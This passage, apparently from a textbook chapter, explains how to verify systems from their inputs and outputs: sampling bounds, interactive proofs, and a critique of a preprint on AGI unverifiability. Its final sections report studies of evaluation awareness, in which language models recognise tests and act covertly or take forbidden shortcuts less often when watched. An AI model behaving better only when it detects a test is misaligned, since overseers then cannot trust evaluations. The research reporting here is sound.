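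Knowing how the system works can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. A logistic regression adds a separate contribution for each feature to the logarithm of the odds, so one query for a baseline applicant and one for each of the 30 ways to change a single feature determine all 1,048,576 answers. The bank can test whether the scorer works this way by querying 300 more lists at random. If all 300 answers match the predictions, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of lists deviate from them.

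### Dependence

The example of women and loans showed that two probabilities do not fix the probability that both events happen. They do limit it, sometimes from below as well as above. If event A has probability 0.5 and event B has probability 0.6, the probability of both can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Among 100 cases, 50 have A and 60 have B, which makes 110 in total, so at least ten cases must have both. At most, all 50 cases with A also have B. The general rule, known as the Fréchet bounds, is

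max(0, Pr(A) + Pr(B) − 1) ≤ Pr(A and B) ≤ min(Pr(A), Pr(B))

More trials on the separate events do not narrow this range. If the checker lacks the conditional probability that the "and" rule needs, she can use a sample that records both events for each case. This may require no extra tests. A hospital can count the patients who have both chickenpox and hepatitis if it tests the same 738 patients for both diseases, but not if it tests a different group for each.

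When only the probability of each event is known, the range of possible values for their combined probability can become almost useless as the number of events grows. If a system passes each of ten checks with probability 0.9, the probability that it passes all ten lies between 0 and 0.9. The bounds can still be good enough for rare failures. If each of ten components fails with probability 0.001, the probability that at least one fails is between 0.001 and 0.01, regardless of how the failures depend on one another.

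### Inputs that nobody has tried

A checker who sees only inputs and outputs also faces a logical limit:

1. Her verdict depends only on the inputs she tries and the outputs she sees.
2. She leaves some inputs untried.
3. For any system A, there is a system B that gives the same outputs on every input she tries and different outputs on some of the others.
4. She therefore gives A and B the same verdict.
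5. If A has the property she is checking and B lacks it, her verdict is wrong for one of them.

The argument also covers a checker who chooses each input based on earlier answers. A and B give her the same answers, so she makes the same choices for both. B is easy to build. For example, it could run A but refuse one combination of age, income and address.

Step 5 matters for properties of all inputs, such as "the copy never differs from M1 by more than ε", but not for claims about the tried inputs alone. Step 2 fails if the bank can query every list. The argument also gives no reason to think that B is likely.

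This limit resembles *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, but applies under different conditions. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. This holds even for a checker who can read the whole program. However, the theorem rules out only a single method for all programs, so she may still be able to prove the property for a particular program. It also does not apply to ReLU networks, for which Tarski's method can settle any first-order query. The argument about untried inputs applies to these networks, and even to a simple lookup table, but only while the checker cannot inspect their internals.

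### A claim that safety is unverifiable

In the single-author preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) combines both limits into the much broader claim that no algorithm can certify in general that an AGI will stay safe as it changes. AGI here means a system that can compute anything a computer can and can rewrite its own program.

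One of its theorems concerns verifiers that inspect a finite "window" of inputs at each stage and approve the system if everything in the window is correct. For any such verifier, there is a sequence of unsafe systems that it approves at every stage. The proof makes the system at each stage correct inside that stage's window and wrong everywhere else.

The construction is a version of the five steps above, and it supports a weaker conclusion than the title suggests. It requires the windows to be fixed in advance so that the systems can be built to fit them. A checker who draws inputs at random after the system is complete does not meet this condition. Since the systems in the proof are wrong on *every* input outside the window, a few random inputs from a wide range would probably reveal the errors. The preprint argues that statistical testing has the same problem, but its proof for that case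 also uses a known test set, the numbers from 0 to t.

Gumbau Mezquita also counts a system as unsafe if it fails on a single input, whereas a bank may accept a small error rate. He concedes that a fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though the computation may take too long in practice. He also accepts that whether a particular system ever fails outside its tests is an empirical question that cannot be settled by a general theorem.

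### Sampling the inputs met in use

System B in step 3 depends on which inputs the checker tries. Random sampling answers the argument about untried inputs if the system is fixed before she draws her inputs, because nobody can then have built the system to fit them.

If M1 and M3 make the same decision for 300 randomly drawn applicants, the bank can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the two disagree on at most about 1% of that population. The calculation is the same whether there are a million condition lists or infinitely many.

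This guarantee is about a share of cases, so if one applicant in 10,000 has a certain condition list, M3 could be wrong about that list every time and still pass. The guarantee also requires that the sample come from the population in which the bank will use the system, and applicants may change after the test.

For language models, developers can approximate this population by replaying real conversations. They remove personal details, stop each conversation partway and let the new model continue it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper published by OpenAI, compared this method with a set of deliberately challenging prompts. In the 13 cases where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of more than 1.5, replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, and the challenging prompts 7 times. Thirteen cases are few, but the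 difference fits the theory, since challenging prompts are not a random sample of what users write.

### Assumptions about structure

A checker can also rule out B by assuming that the system is *smooth*, meaning that similar inputs get similar outputs. Suppose she knows that M1's and M3's scores each change by at most 0.10 for each €10,000 of income. The difference between the scores then changes by at most 0.20 for each €10,000. She queries both systems at 20 incomes, from €2,500 to €97,500 in steps of €5,000. Every income up to €100,000 is within €2,500 of one of these, so if the scores agree at all 20, they differ by at most 0.05 anywhere in that range.

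This works much less well with many inputs. For ten inputs of the same kind, the same guarantee requires a grid with 200 values per input, or about 10²³ queries. The limit of 0.10 also needs separate justification, since 20 queries cannot rule out a sharp spike between two of them. With white-box access, the checker can calculate such a limit from the weights or prove the property directly by the methods described earlier, provided the system is small enough.

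Assumptions about computing time can also help, at least in theory. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees a function's inputs and outputs one by one, eventually including every input, and revises its guess each time. He proved that no learner can settle on the right answer for every function that a program can compute on all inputs. In *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, Papazov and Flammarion (2025) prove that a learner can settle on the right answer if it knows that the function belongs to a class with limited computing time, such as the functions computable in polynomial time, or if each observation includes a rough upper limit on how long the computation took. But the learner may not know when it has reached the right answer, so this is little help to a bank that has to decide by a deadline.

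### Interactive proofs

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes the usual *interactive proof* as one in which a trustworthy *verifier* with limited resources gets help from a powerful but untrustworthy *prover*. The verifier asks questions that a dishonest prover is unlikely to answer correctly.

Suppose a supplier claims that M3's outputs are clearly different from M1's, but the bank cannot see any difference. The bank secretly tosses a coin to choose M1 or M3, runs it, and shows the supplier the output. The supplier then names the system, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the two systems behaved identically, the supplier could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right every time. Twenty correct answers would therefore convince the bank that the systems differ, but the bank would not learn what the difference is.

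The bank usually wants proof of a match, or proof that a model is good, which is harder to establish. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, studied how to check the result of training with less effort than retraining. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) explains that they concentrate on *agnostic* learning, where the permitted class need not contain a perfect rule.

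If some rule in the class is known to be perfect, the verifier only has to measure the error of the prover's rule on random examples. According to *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024), this takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, regardless of the size of the inputs. In the agnostic case, where no rule is known to be perfect, measuring an error of 20% does not show whether another rule in the class has an error of 5%. The prover's answers must therefore also establish that no rule in the class is much better.

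Goldwasser and colleagues found a class of rules for which checking takes far fewer examples than learning, and another for which it takes almost as many. Herman and Rothblum (2022) extended the approach to properties of distributions, and *Refereed Learning* (2025) draws on both lines of work. These protocols protect the verifier against a dishonest prover, but the guarantee applies only to the distribution that the verifier's random examples come from.

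### When a system can recognise a test

Random sampling works only if the system treats a test case as it would treat the same case in use. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only then. Running more tests of the same kind would not have revealed this.

For language models, the ability to tell tests from ordinary use is known as *evaluation awareness*, a term that does not imply consciousness. Suppose a model treats a share t of test cases as tests, and mistakes a share u of real cases for tests. Let f₁ be its failure rate when it treats a case as a test, and f₀ its failure rate otherwise. If these two rates are the same in both settings, then

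failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (t − u) × (f₀ − f₁)

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests (t = 0.80) and mistakes 15% of real cases for tests (u = 0.15). If it never fails when it classifies a case as a test (f₁ = 0) and fails 10% of the time otherwise (f₀ = 0.10), it fails in 2% of tests but in 8.5% of real cases. A sample of 10,000 tests would give a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%, which excludes the real failure rate. If the model recognised every test, it would never fail one. The failure rates in tests and real use are equal if the model cannot tell the two apart (t = u), or if it behaves the same way in both (f₀ = f₁).

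There is evidence that some models behave differently when they notice they are being tested. In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, took written reasoning in which a model had noted that it was in a test and removed those remarks. The model then acted covertly more often, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the reasoning.

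Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. In November 2026, OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real sessions of Codex, its programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, depending on the model. But all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

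How the models interpreted the test seems to explain part of this. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when their reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they concluded that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. The test and real cases were only roughly comparable, so the exact gaps are uncertain. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, which suggests that a test can rank models correctly even when its failure rates are wrong.

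Even a comparison between two versions can mislead if only one of them reacts to being tested. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Shortcuts without the sentence | Shortcuts with the sentence |
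|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

One sentence doubled the difference between the versions, from 23 to 46 percentage points. The experiment covers a single artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use by having 12 models classify 746 transcripts. Their AUROC, the same measure as the credit model's AUC, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The study asked the models directly, so it measured an ability they may not use unprompted. It also does not include the latest models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness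 in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

A checker cannot rely on a model's answers to show that it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a simple linear classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The real prompts came from chat users and the test prompts from benchmarks, so the classifier may partly have picked up differences in style or topic.

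White-box access can show whether a model's recognition of a test affects its behaviour. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators found internal signs of test recognition that were connected to a specific choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The criticism is fair because nobody can correct the measured failure rates without this information.

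Making tests more realistic, for example by replaying real conversations, reduces t. But when a model uses tools, the developer has to simulate the tools' responses, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these responses can reveal that the situation is artificial. Observing the model in use avoids this problem but is possible only after release, when failures can already do harm.

A credit scorer is a much easier case. The bank can run M3 on every incoming application while M1 still makes the decisions. M3 then receives exactly the data it would receive in use, so nothing in its input distinguishes the test from real use. This does not work for an agent that acts on its surroundings, because each action changes the input it receives next.
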